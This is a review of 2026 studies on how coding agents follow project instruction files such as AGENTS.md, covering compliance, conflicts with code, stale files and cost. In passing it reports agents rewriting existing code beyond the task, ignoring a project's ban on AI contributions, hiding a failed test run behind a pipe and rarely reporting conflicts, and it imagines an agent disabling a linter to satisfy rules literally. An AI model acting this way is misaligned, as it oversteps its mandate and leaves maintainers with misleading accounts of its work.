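| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Layout | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |

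None of these variables had a statistically detectable effect. The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a new button, 71.3% when building an analytics page, and 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, so it is unclear whether that caused the lower rate.

Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing there is none. For length, McMillan also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The data favoured no effect by about ten to one, or by between five to one and fifty to one under other assumptions about the expected size of the effect. This is good evidence that compliance with the marker rule doesn't steadily fall as a file grows from 25 to 500 lines. The longest file had only about 5,000 tokens,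 so compliance could still fall in much larger files.

The results for position and layout have no such support. The comment was 5.9 percentage points less common when the rule was on the last line than when it was near the top. The margin of error is about six points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 12 points, although McMillan writes that the study rules out effects larger than about six. The study therefore gives teams no reason to stop putting key rules first.

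The marker may also be a poor stand-in for harder rules. It takes one line, applies to every function and never interferes with the task. In the invoice project, an agent must notice that it is about to add a dependency, then stop to ask a maintainer. A longer file could make the agent more likely to fail to notice this, even if it has no effect on the marker. McMillan measured only the marker rule, so the study can't show whether agents followed the rest of a 500-line file.

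### Compliance within a session

The largest effect McMillan measured was within sessions. With each further function an agent wrote, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of a violation, so the same change in odds costs more percentage points in the middle of the scale than near the top:

```
Starting at 95%:      odds = 0.95 / 0.05        = 19
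15 functions later:   19 × 0.944^15             ≈ 8.0
Chance of compliance: 8.0 / (8.0 + 1)           ≈ 89%

Starting at 65%:      odds = 0.65 / 0.35        ≈ 1.86
15 functions later:   1.86 × 0.944^15           ≈ 0.78
Chance of compliance: 0.78 / (0.78 + 1)         ≈ 44%
```

The second starting point is closer to the average in the study.

The decline varied by task. When agents added a login system, compliance dipped and then recovered, with no overall trend. When they built the analytics page, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function. In two thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, agents omitted the comment at least once, typically first at the fourth function. After the first omission, they still added the comment to 55% of functions, so they hadn't permanently stopped following the rule.

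The kind of code also changed as sessions went on. On the analytics page, compliance in files for reusable components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high in files for whole pages. The later functions themselves may therefore have caused part of the decline.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't set out to test it, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, but it appeared again with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second project. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the session, but the study didn't test them.

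### Rules in the file and rules in the chat

Each of McMillan's sessions had one user message. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges, with 100 tasks that averaged seven messages each. The user first asks for a basic version of a program, then adds or changes features. The instruction file starts with up to eight rules, and each message can add or replace up to two. Scripts and judge agents checked about 13 rules per turn.

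Eleven models did the tasks in Claude Code. These are four of them:

| Model | Rules followed, turns 1–2 | Rules followed, turns 9–10 | Turns with no violation, turns 1–2 | Turns with no violation, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

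All 11 models got worse, but session length may not explain the whole decline. New messages can leave the agent with more rules to follow, and only the longest tasks reach the ninth turn.

Rules in the instruction file faded less than rules in the user's messages. Agents also had more trouble when a message replaced an earlier rule than when it added a new one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule interferes with its replacement because both are in the conversation. If so, a team that changes a rule could update the file and start a new session without the old version.

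Wen and colleagues recommend keeping important rules in the instruction file, but their comparison only partly supports this because the file and the messages contained different rules. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested the same rule in the instruction file and in the task description. Agents followed it in all 60 runs for each placement, and in none of the 60 runs without it. Because both placements had perfect scores, the experiment couldn't show whether either was better.

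The two studies of long sessions are compatible because they make different comparisons. McMillan tracked compliance with one file rule across the code an agent wrote in response to a single request, while Wen and colleagues compared file rules with chat rules over several requests. Compliance with a file rule can fall as a session goes on and still fall less than compliance with a chat rule.

### How many rules a model can follow

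The best-known evidence for short files is about the number of rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. On this test, called IFScale, even the best models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. In its review of earlier work, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that some models were nearly perfect up to a threshold, while others declined gradually or fell off early. Models were also more likely to follow instructions near the start of the list, most clearly when it had 150 to 200 instructions.

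These limits are out of date for current models. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test. Three models from the original study performed about as they had before, but the newest models included all 500 words. With longer lists, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them at most lengths up to 5,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, concludes that skills no longer need to be short. It also warns that including listed words doesn't show that a model can follow every kind of instruction.

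Models can follow far fewer rules when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them up to 12 rules for a short text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. The order of the rules made almost no difference.

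The same model can thus fit thousands of required words into a report and still struggle to follow seven rules at once. A required word only has to appear once, whereas a limit on sentence length applies to every sentence. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules that the model had to keep track of throughout. A convention such as storing money in whole cents is more like the sentence limit, because it applies wherever the agent handles an amount.

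A longer list makes the model less likely to follow every rule, even when each rule is easy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) mostly tested rules that required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Small chances of failure add up, as in the earlier example of 20 rules, so a small drop in how often the model follows each rule can cause a large drop in how often it follows all of them.

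Eliav also found that Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with 40 or more rules when they were in a table or continuous prose. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

The evidence from code is older. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length in 97% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when there were five other rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance fell from 99% to 20%. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words, and models did worse when they were longer or had more constraints, though longer instructions may also contain harder constraints.

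These results are consistent with McMillan's finding on length, because McMillan added text around one simple rule and checked only that rule, whereas these studies added rules that the model had to follow at the same time. A team that wants to shorten its file should therefore probably focus more on the number of rules than on the number of lines.

### Long input

Even a short file ends up in a long context once the agent has read code and run commands for an hour. Earlier research found that models retrieve facts best from the beginning or end of a long input and worst from the middle. In another test that Kutomanov reviews, the question and the relevant passage shared no words, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

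Newer models can handle more text, at least on simpler questions. All five models in Eliav's study answered questions about an invented world almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 got between 67% and 87% right, depending on the format of the text. Many of its failures were refusals rather than wrong answers.

Looking up a fact when asked is easier than remembering a rule that nobody mentions, so these figures can't be read directly as compliance rates. Kutomanov also describes a test with 50-turn conversations, in which compliance fell by more than 11% with one rule and more than 38% with several. In a separate test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. This supports McMillan's suggestion to repeat rules during a session, though neither test involved coding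 agents.

### Prohibitions and random rules

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether rules helped Claude Code solve programming tasks, not whether the agent followed them. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without rules, and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. Even rules for the wrong kind of programming seemed to help. The researchers suggest that having any rules makes the agent work more carefully.

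A simpler explanation is that the agent did unusually badly in the runs without rules. All seven sets of rules beat the 50.0% it scored in those runs. That would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they all used the same baseline. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same 58 tasks without rules in a second experiment, the agent solved 60.3%, more than it had solved with at least three of the seven sets. Giving it up to 50 rules in that experiment did not clearly change its success rate.

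The researchers then removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate on 35 tasks by more than five points, and removing any of four others raised it by more than five. The three helpful rules prohibited refactoring (reorganising) unrelated code, changing unrelated files and adding dependencies. The four harmful rules all told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style or handle unusual cases.

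This pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. With a cut-off of ten points instead of five, the evidence for a difference between prohibitions and other rules disappears.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of wording and content. All three helpful rules keep the agent from doing extra work, while at least some of the harmful ones give it more to do. To test wording alone, the researchers would have to compare "do not refactor unrelated code" with a positive version such as "change only the code that the task concerns".

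*Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends writing rules that state what the agent should do and why. It bases this recommendation on psychology and on research into training models with written principles, not on experiments with coding agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports that in practice, when developers correct an agent's mistakes, they most often add a prohibition.

The evidence on emphatic wording is even thinner. McMillan's rule used "MUST" to require the comment at the start of functions, but agents still left it out of about a third of them. Every version of the file used that word, so the study can't show whether agents would have followed a calmer rule less often. Vercel tested two instructions for opening a skill, and the one with "MUST" did worse. But the two also set a different order of work, so the emphatic wording may not have caused the difference.

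## When the file conflicts with the code or another instruction

Even a short, clear rule causes an agent trouble if something else in its context conflicts with it. The existing code may do the opposite, the system prompt or the user may require something different, or another line in the same file may contradict the rule.

### The file against the existing code

Suppose the invoice team stored money as decimal numbers, recorded that in AGENTS.md, and later converted the code to whole cents without updating the file. An agent adding a discount feature would then read in the file that money is stored as decimals, but find whole cents in every module.

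For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files conflicted with their code. In one, the file required `print` for status messages while all the code used the `logging` library. The agent got a feature request that didn't mention conventions but forced four or five choices between following the file and following the code. For each of 16 kinds of convention, the file and the code swapped sides across projects, so a model's own preferences couldn't favour either one overall. Claude Code and Codex CLI each did every project twice with only the project's file and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total.

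Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
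| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict but followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI's rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

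Claude Code was less likely to follow the file on money and configuration, where it did so in fewer than half of its choices. But Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which other agents obeyed an outdated rule and wrote decimal arithmetic in code that used whole cents.

The extra sentence required the agent to follow existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list the disagreements in its final reply. It raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. All 160 runs with the sentence passed the tests, compared with 89.4% of those without it. Xu and Wu didn't test the two halves of the sentence separately, so the reporting requirement may have contributed to the change.

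### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to message roles. The harness delivers the instruction file in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lower. From this, they correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction favouring the code would reverse the outcome.

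However, the experiment never varied the role itself, for example by pasting the existing code into the user's message or leaving the rules in an ordinary file for the agent to open with a tool. The results could equally be explained by the fact that a rule states what to do, while code only shows what somebody once did.

Emphatic framing isn't necessary for an agent to follow the file. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md by telling the model that the file's instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it has to follow them to the letter. Codex CLI adds no such text, yet it followed the file more often than Claude Code did. The weakening note that TechTrenches describes could still be elsewhere in Claude Code's message.

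*Precedent or Intent?* tested how agents add an endpoint to a small web application with six existing endpoints they could copy. When no rule covered the choice, agents abandoned their usual solution in 359 of 360 runs if all six endpoints did the opposite. Location also mattered. Agents imitated three examples in 96% of runs when the examples were in files for the same kind of data, but in only 4% when they were in files for another kind.

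The researchers then asked for something that none of the six endpoints did. They stated a rule, showed a code example in the task description, or did both. The requests covered whether to return identifiers as text or numbers and whether to wrap the reply in an outer `data` object.

| Guidance in the task | Text identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 | Text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol | Outer object, Sonnet 4.6 | Outer object, GPT-6 Sol | Total |
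|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 60 of 60 |

(Each count includes only runs that also passed the tests.)

The example and the rule had the same role because they arrived in the same message. GPT-6 Sol treated them alike, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the example in 8 of 30 runs and the rule in all 30, so role can't fully explain that model's behavior. Unlike the example, the rule stated that it took precedence over the existing code, which may explain the difference. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file had almost the same effect. With the rule, 117 of 120 runs succeeded, compared with none of 120 without it.

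The 59 successes in 60 runs and the 90.1% that followed an outdated file both result from agents' obedience to the file, which helps a team whose file is right and harms one whose file is out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises a direct comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues. When a written standard agreed with the code, agents chose the better of two practices in every scored decision. They did so in 33% of decisions when there was no standard and in none when the standard prescribed the worse practice, so a wrong standard was worse than having none.

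### When the code is behind the file

The sentence Xu and Wu recommend assumes the code is right. But teams also write down conventions before the code follows them, for example when replacing a library.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke at least 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned the MUI library because the team was removing it, but the code still imported it in 132 places. By the end of the study, 74 imports remained.

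An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its context might take those imports as permission to add another, which would undo part of the team's work. Nobody seems to have tested this. Without such a sentence, agents appear to copy forbidden imports only rarely. Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in 5 of 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent and in 9 of 5,752 other commits, too few to show a difference between the two groups. But most of the commits in both groups may have had no reason to use the forbidden code.

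Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For an invoice service halfway through its conversion, that could be:

```
- New code stores money as whole cents. `src/reports/` still uses
  decimals. We are converting it one file at a time, so don't copy
  its style, and don't convert it as part of another task.
```

The last clause is meant to prevent rewrites like Codex CLI's. A team can keep a general preference for existing code and name exceptions this way, so the agent knows in each case whether the code or the file is out of date.

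### The file against the system prompt or the user

Huang and colleagues ran a separate pilot for Harness-IF in April 2026 to test which of two contradictory instructions agents follow. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the rules in each pair in two of five places: the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the user's message, a tool description or a skill description. They swapped the two rules in half of the runs so that models' existing tendency to follow one rule wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of its location. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 916 runs, and a program identified a clear winner in 889 of them.

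The system prompt, the instruction file and the user's message tied for first place, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions last at 4.56. Huang and colleagues also fitted a strength score for each place, from which one can estimate how often agents would side with the instruction file:

```
Chance of following the rule in place A over the rule in place B:
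  1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),  where a and b are the strength scores

Instruction file (0.65) against:
  the user's message (0.60)      1 / (1 + e^−0.05)  ≈  51%
  the system prompt (0.57)       1 / (1 + e^−0.08)  ≈  52%
  a tool description (−0.53)     1 / (1 + e^−1.18)  ≈  76%
  a skill description (−1.29)    1 / (1 + e^−1.94)  ≈  87%
```

The user's message did not come first, so agents were not simply giving priority to the latest text. The system prompt did not come first either, so they were not strictly applying the trained ranking of roles. The even split is an average over models and rules, so the 51% figure could combine one model that nearly always follows the file with another that nearly always follows the user. Only six of the nine models individually produced the full ordering.

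The low position of skill descriptions is easy to overlook. In Harness-IF's main test, where rules didn't contradict each other, agents followed the rules in skill descriptions almost as often (78.6%) as those in the project file. A skill might therefore work well until somebody adds a conflicting line to AGENTS.md.

These conflicts were over style, and the agent could finish its task either way. The tie probably doesn't extend to rules that would stop the task. When Yang and colleagues quoted a project's ban on AI contributions in AGENTS.md, agents still carried out the user's request in nearly every run.

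A user who wants an exception can remove the doubt by mentioning the rule: "Put this endpoint in `orders.py`, despite the separate-file rule in AGENTS.md." The pilot didn't test such requests, but the written rule in *Precedent or Intent?* also mentioned what it overrode.

### One rule against another

Two sensible rules can clash in a case that neither author foresaw. Suppose the invoice file contains these lines:

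```
- Never edit a file in `migrations/` that is already on main.
- Fix every linter error before you commit.
```

An instruction file might say not to edit old migrations and also require all code to pass the linter. These rules don't conflict until a new version of the linter reports an unused import in an old migration. The agent then breaks the first rule if it deletes the import and the second if it leaves it. It could also turn off the linter for that folder, which satisfies both rules literally, but the team may never have wanted that.

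A stated priority settles the matter:

```
- Never edit a file in `migrations/` that is already on main, even
  to fix a linter error. Report the error instead.
```

A reason covers more cases:

```
- Never edit a file in `migrations/` that is already on main. Each
  database keeps a checksum of the migrations it has run, so even
  a change of spacing blocks the next deployment.
```

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. From this version, an agent can infer that it should also leave the old files alone when asked to reformat the project or add a copyright notice to every file. The priority requires less inference, so a team could include both if mistakes would be serious.

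There is better evidence for stating priorities than for stating reasons. Xu and Wu's sentence competed with the project's file, which still required the outdated conventions. The sentence was in the more general file, which both harnesses place first. Even so, agents followed it in nine choices out of ten, so a stated priority can outweigh a more specific rule that comes later. It is unknown whether a reason would work as well. Few teams could find out from their own files, since most directives in Zarzycki's census had no stated reason.

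### How files go out of date

Many files never change after they are created. The share was 38% in the 3,346 open-source projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, and 73.8% in 441 company repositories, according to a study that Xu and Wu cite. An unchanged file may still be correct, and frequent edits don't always remove errors. Mehtiyev and colleagues found an outdated line that had survived 13 later edits to its file.

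Ghimire and Damian compared instruction files with the code. They extracted 41,090 mentions of folders and files and, after checking a sample by hand, estimated that 2.2% were wrong. The rate for READMEs was 3.5%. If errors were spread evenly, a project with the median of nine such mentions would have about an 18% chance of at least one error. Xu and Wu report that Treude and Baltes flagged outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories, which is roughly in line with that figure.

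Slightly more than half of the wrong paths had never been right. The others typically became outdated within three weeks of being written, perhaps because the code was still taking shape. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the paths that became outdated, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining 39% were still there when the study ended, a median of 59 days after the move, so a path that isn't fixed in the commit that breaks it tends to stay wrong.

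A file can have faults even when every statement in it is correct. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes "blind references", which name a document without explaining what it is for. An agent may then ignore an important document or load a long one unnecessarily. Another common fault is a file that an agent generated and nobody reviewed, according to Xu and Wu's summary of the same study.

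*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving the guidance a specific owner, who reviews it when the build system, project structure or release process changes. Its author had let one file grow to 35 rules while the header still listed 29.

### Who notices

Agents encounter outdated lines in instruction files more often than anyone else, but they rarely report them. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from active projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave the command `pytest tests/ifds`, although the tests had moved to another folder.

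When the file gave an old test path, agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The test command found no tests and failed, but the agents had piped its output through `tail` to shorten it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. A line about where to add new components misled agents in 55 of 80 runs, while a line about the location of a file that no task needed misled them in none of 84.

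In total, agents followed an outdated path in 133 runs and worked around it in 130 of them. They mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of their final replies. In all 732 runs, no agent corrected the instruction file or proposed a correction in its reply. The task was to fix a bug, so the agents weren't responsible for maintaining the documentation, but agents in every later session would encounter the same outdated path.

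These agents seem to report conflicts much less often than Claude Code did in Xu and Wu's study, where the same Sonnet model reported the conflict almost every time. Timing may explain part of the difference. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the problem with the old test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 runs. With vaguer reports, it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20. A conflict over code the agent has just written is also recent when it writes its reply. Xu and Wu's request to list every disagreement might therefore help with outdated paths too, but neither study tested that.

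People usually notice a conflict only when something fails. *Codified Context* (2026) reports two cases where outdated specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. The project now has a script that compares recent commits with a list of which document covers which files. At the start of a session, the script warns the agent if the code has changed but the document covering it hasn't.

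Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses could flag missing paths when they load an instruction file. They advise maintainers to correct an outdated line instead of deleting it, because Sonnet needed as many tool calls with no test command as with the wrong one. A script can detect a missing folder, but not whether a team that once used `print` now wants `logging`, because both still work.

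## Effects on task success and cost

An agent can follow every line of a correct, up-to-date instruction file and still fail to fix a bug. Compliance studies such as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* therefore do not show whether a file helps agents complete more work or lowers the cost of doing it. To measure these effects, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without the file. Three studies did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One found higher costs, one found shorter runs, and one found no change in correctness.

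### No file, a generated file and the developers' own

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects that have no developer-written instruction file. The researchers built the second set from 12 less familiar projects that do have one. It contains 138 bug fixes and small features. The paper's first version, from February 2026, calls this set AGENTbench, and the current version calls it CTXBench.

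Each agent did every task once without a file and once with a file that it had generated using its harness's recommended command. On CTXBench, it also did each task with the file the project's developers had written. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed. These are the CTXBench results, with the average cost per task in brackets:

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
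|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Developers' files raised success on CTXBench by 2.4 percentage points on average, and generated files lowered it by 1.8. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered it by about half a point. The first version's introduction gives the CTXBench changes as 4% and 3%. Those figures match the relative changes, since 62.0 is 4% more than 59.6, but press coverage reported the 4% as four percentage points. The first version's abstract also states that context files tend to reduce success, although developers' files increased it in that version's own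 results.

Each average depends heavily on one agent, so neither describes a typical agent. Over 552 runs, agents solved a net 13 more tasks with the developers' files, and 11 of those came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model. With generated files, they solved a net ten fewer, and Claude Code alone solved 11 fewer. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating all runs as independent, gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +8 percentage points for the gain from developers' files. The real interval is probably narrower because each agent did the same tasks in every condition, but chance could still explain much of the gain.

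The rise in cost is much more certain. Generated files raised it by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by an average of 19%. The paper's text gives 19% as the maximum for developers' files, but the costs above show that it is the average, since the increase for GPT-5.2 was 42%. Chance alone would rarely produce as large an increase as developers' files did (p = 0.013), and the evidence for generated files is stronger.

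### More testing, no more solutions

The extra cost came from agents following the instructions in the files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when none did. Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Instruction files written by developers added about three steps per task.

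Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. Their evidence is that models used more tokens for reasoning before acting when given developers' files, 20% more for GPT-5.2 but only 2% more for GPT-5.1 mini. The models could also have reasoned more just because they had more to do.

In a later experiment, the researchers removed one section at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the section on testing reduced the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBench and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate didn't change significantly on either benchmark. In the invoice project, the line about `make test-unit` could likewise raise costs without significantly changing the success rate. It would make the agent run more tests, which costs money every time but changes the outcome only when a test exposes a mistake that the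 agent can fix.

Codebase overviews did not help agents find relevant files faster. Eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files included an overview, yet agents took about as many steps to reach a file they needed to change with an instruction file as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an instruction file because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context.

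The results changed when the researchers generated the instruction files as before but then deleted the projects' other documentation, including all remaining Markdown files, the `docs/` folders and the example code. Generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. A generated file mostly repeats what the agent can read elsewhere, so it helps when there is nothing else to read. But the generated files had an advantage in this test because the model wrote them while it could still see the documentation.

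### Shorter runs on small tasks

The second study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found savings instead. Lulla and colleagues had Codex with gpt-5.2-codex recreate 124 merged pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines in at most five code files. Another model wrote the task descriptions from the original changes.

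With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, or 28.6% less time. The median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 16.6%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper gives no confidence intervals.

Output makes up only about 1% of the tokens in a run, and the median for all tokens rose slightly, by 1.3%. That total appears to count some tokens twice, because it adds cached input to an input figure that already includes it. The averages allow a better estimate of cost. Suppose that cached input costs a tenth as much as new input and output costs eight times as much:

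```
Average tokens per run      Without file    With file
  New input                       24,133       22,573
  Cached input                   328,877      296,079
  Output                           5,745        4,591

Cost, in tokens of new input
  Without:  24,133 + 0.1 × 328,877 + 8 × 5,745  ≈  102,981
  With:     22,573 + 0.1 × 296,079 + 8 × 4,591  ≈   88,909
  Saving:   about 14%
```

A few very expensive runs account for much of this saving, and the differences in input were not statistically significant. More importantly, Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked. They compared 50 outputs with the original changes to rule out empty or trivial answers. An agent that skips a necessary step also finishes sooner, so the saving is an improvement only if the agents still succeeded as often.

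### Two agents, three ways to supply the file

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Khatri measured correctness and effort on 17 tasks from three Python repositories, whose instruction files had 248 to 1,236 words. The agent received no context, the full AGENTS.md from the start, or a set of wiki pages to open when needed. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, with three runs per task under each condition.

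| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Khatri's 95% intervals put every difference between conditions within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. These intervals may be too narrow, because most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it passed all nine attempts or none, and such tasks show no difference between conditions. In Khatri's simulations, a study of this size would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

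To see why the files didn't help, Khatri examined four attempts that had narrowly failed. In one, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. In another, it renewed an expired login only after a request failed, but the task required renewing it in advance. No sentence in a general instruction file would have fixed either failure. Khatri also reran two of these tasks with both agents, and the file never turned consistent failure into success. Someone could write the missing design decision into a file only if they knew beforehand which task was coming.

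One file seemed to change how Claude Code worked. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per task without context, 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 times with the wiki page, which had the same content. Its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34 with either one. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in only five tasks, and it could be due to chance. Codex showed no similar reduction.

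### Why the results differ

The findings on correctness are compatible, since a gain of 2.4 points and a loss of 1.8 both fit easily within Khatri's intervals. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a gain of 2.4 points would take roughly 2,000 to 3,500 tasks. Smaller experiments can produce large apparent effects by chance, as *Guardrails Beat Guidance* may have done with its 58 tasks.

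The difference in cost is harder to explain. Codex with GPT-5.2 cost 42% more with developers' files on CTXBench, whereas Codex with a closely related model became faster and probably cheaper in the study by Lulla and colleagues. A longer prompt can't explain why runs got shorter, although Khatri attributes both results to adding text to the prompt. Khatri is also mistaken in suggesting that the studies differed because one used Codex and the other Claude, since two of the four agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* ran in Codex.

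The files' contents are a better explanation. A file can save work by telling the agent where things are, or add work by requiring tests and checks. Lulla and colleagues selected repositories whose files described the project's structure and conventions, and they chose small changes, where finding the right place to edit may be much of the work. On CTXBench, instructions about tools and tests seem to have added more work than the overviews saved. The opshin file reduced testing because it included a warning that the test suite was slow. No study has varied these instructions on the same small tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

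Instruction files helped more when they supplied knowledge the agent lacked, as in the test without other documentation and in Vercel's tests with new Next.js functions. All three experiments mainly used ordinary changes to working projects, where the agent could find most of what it needed in the code.

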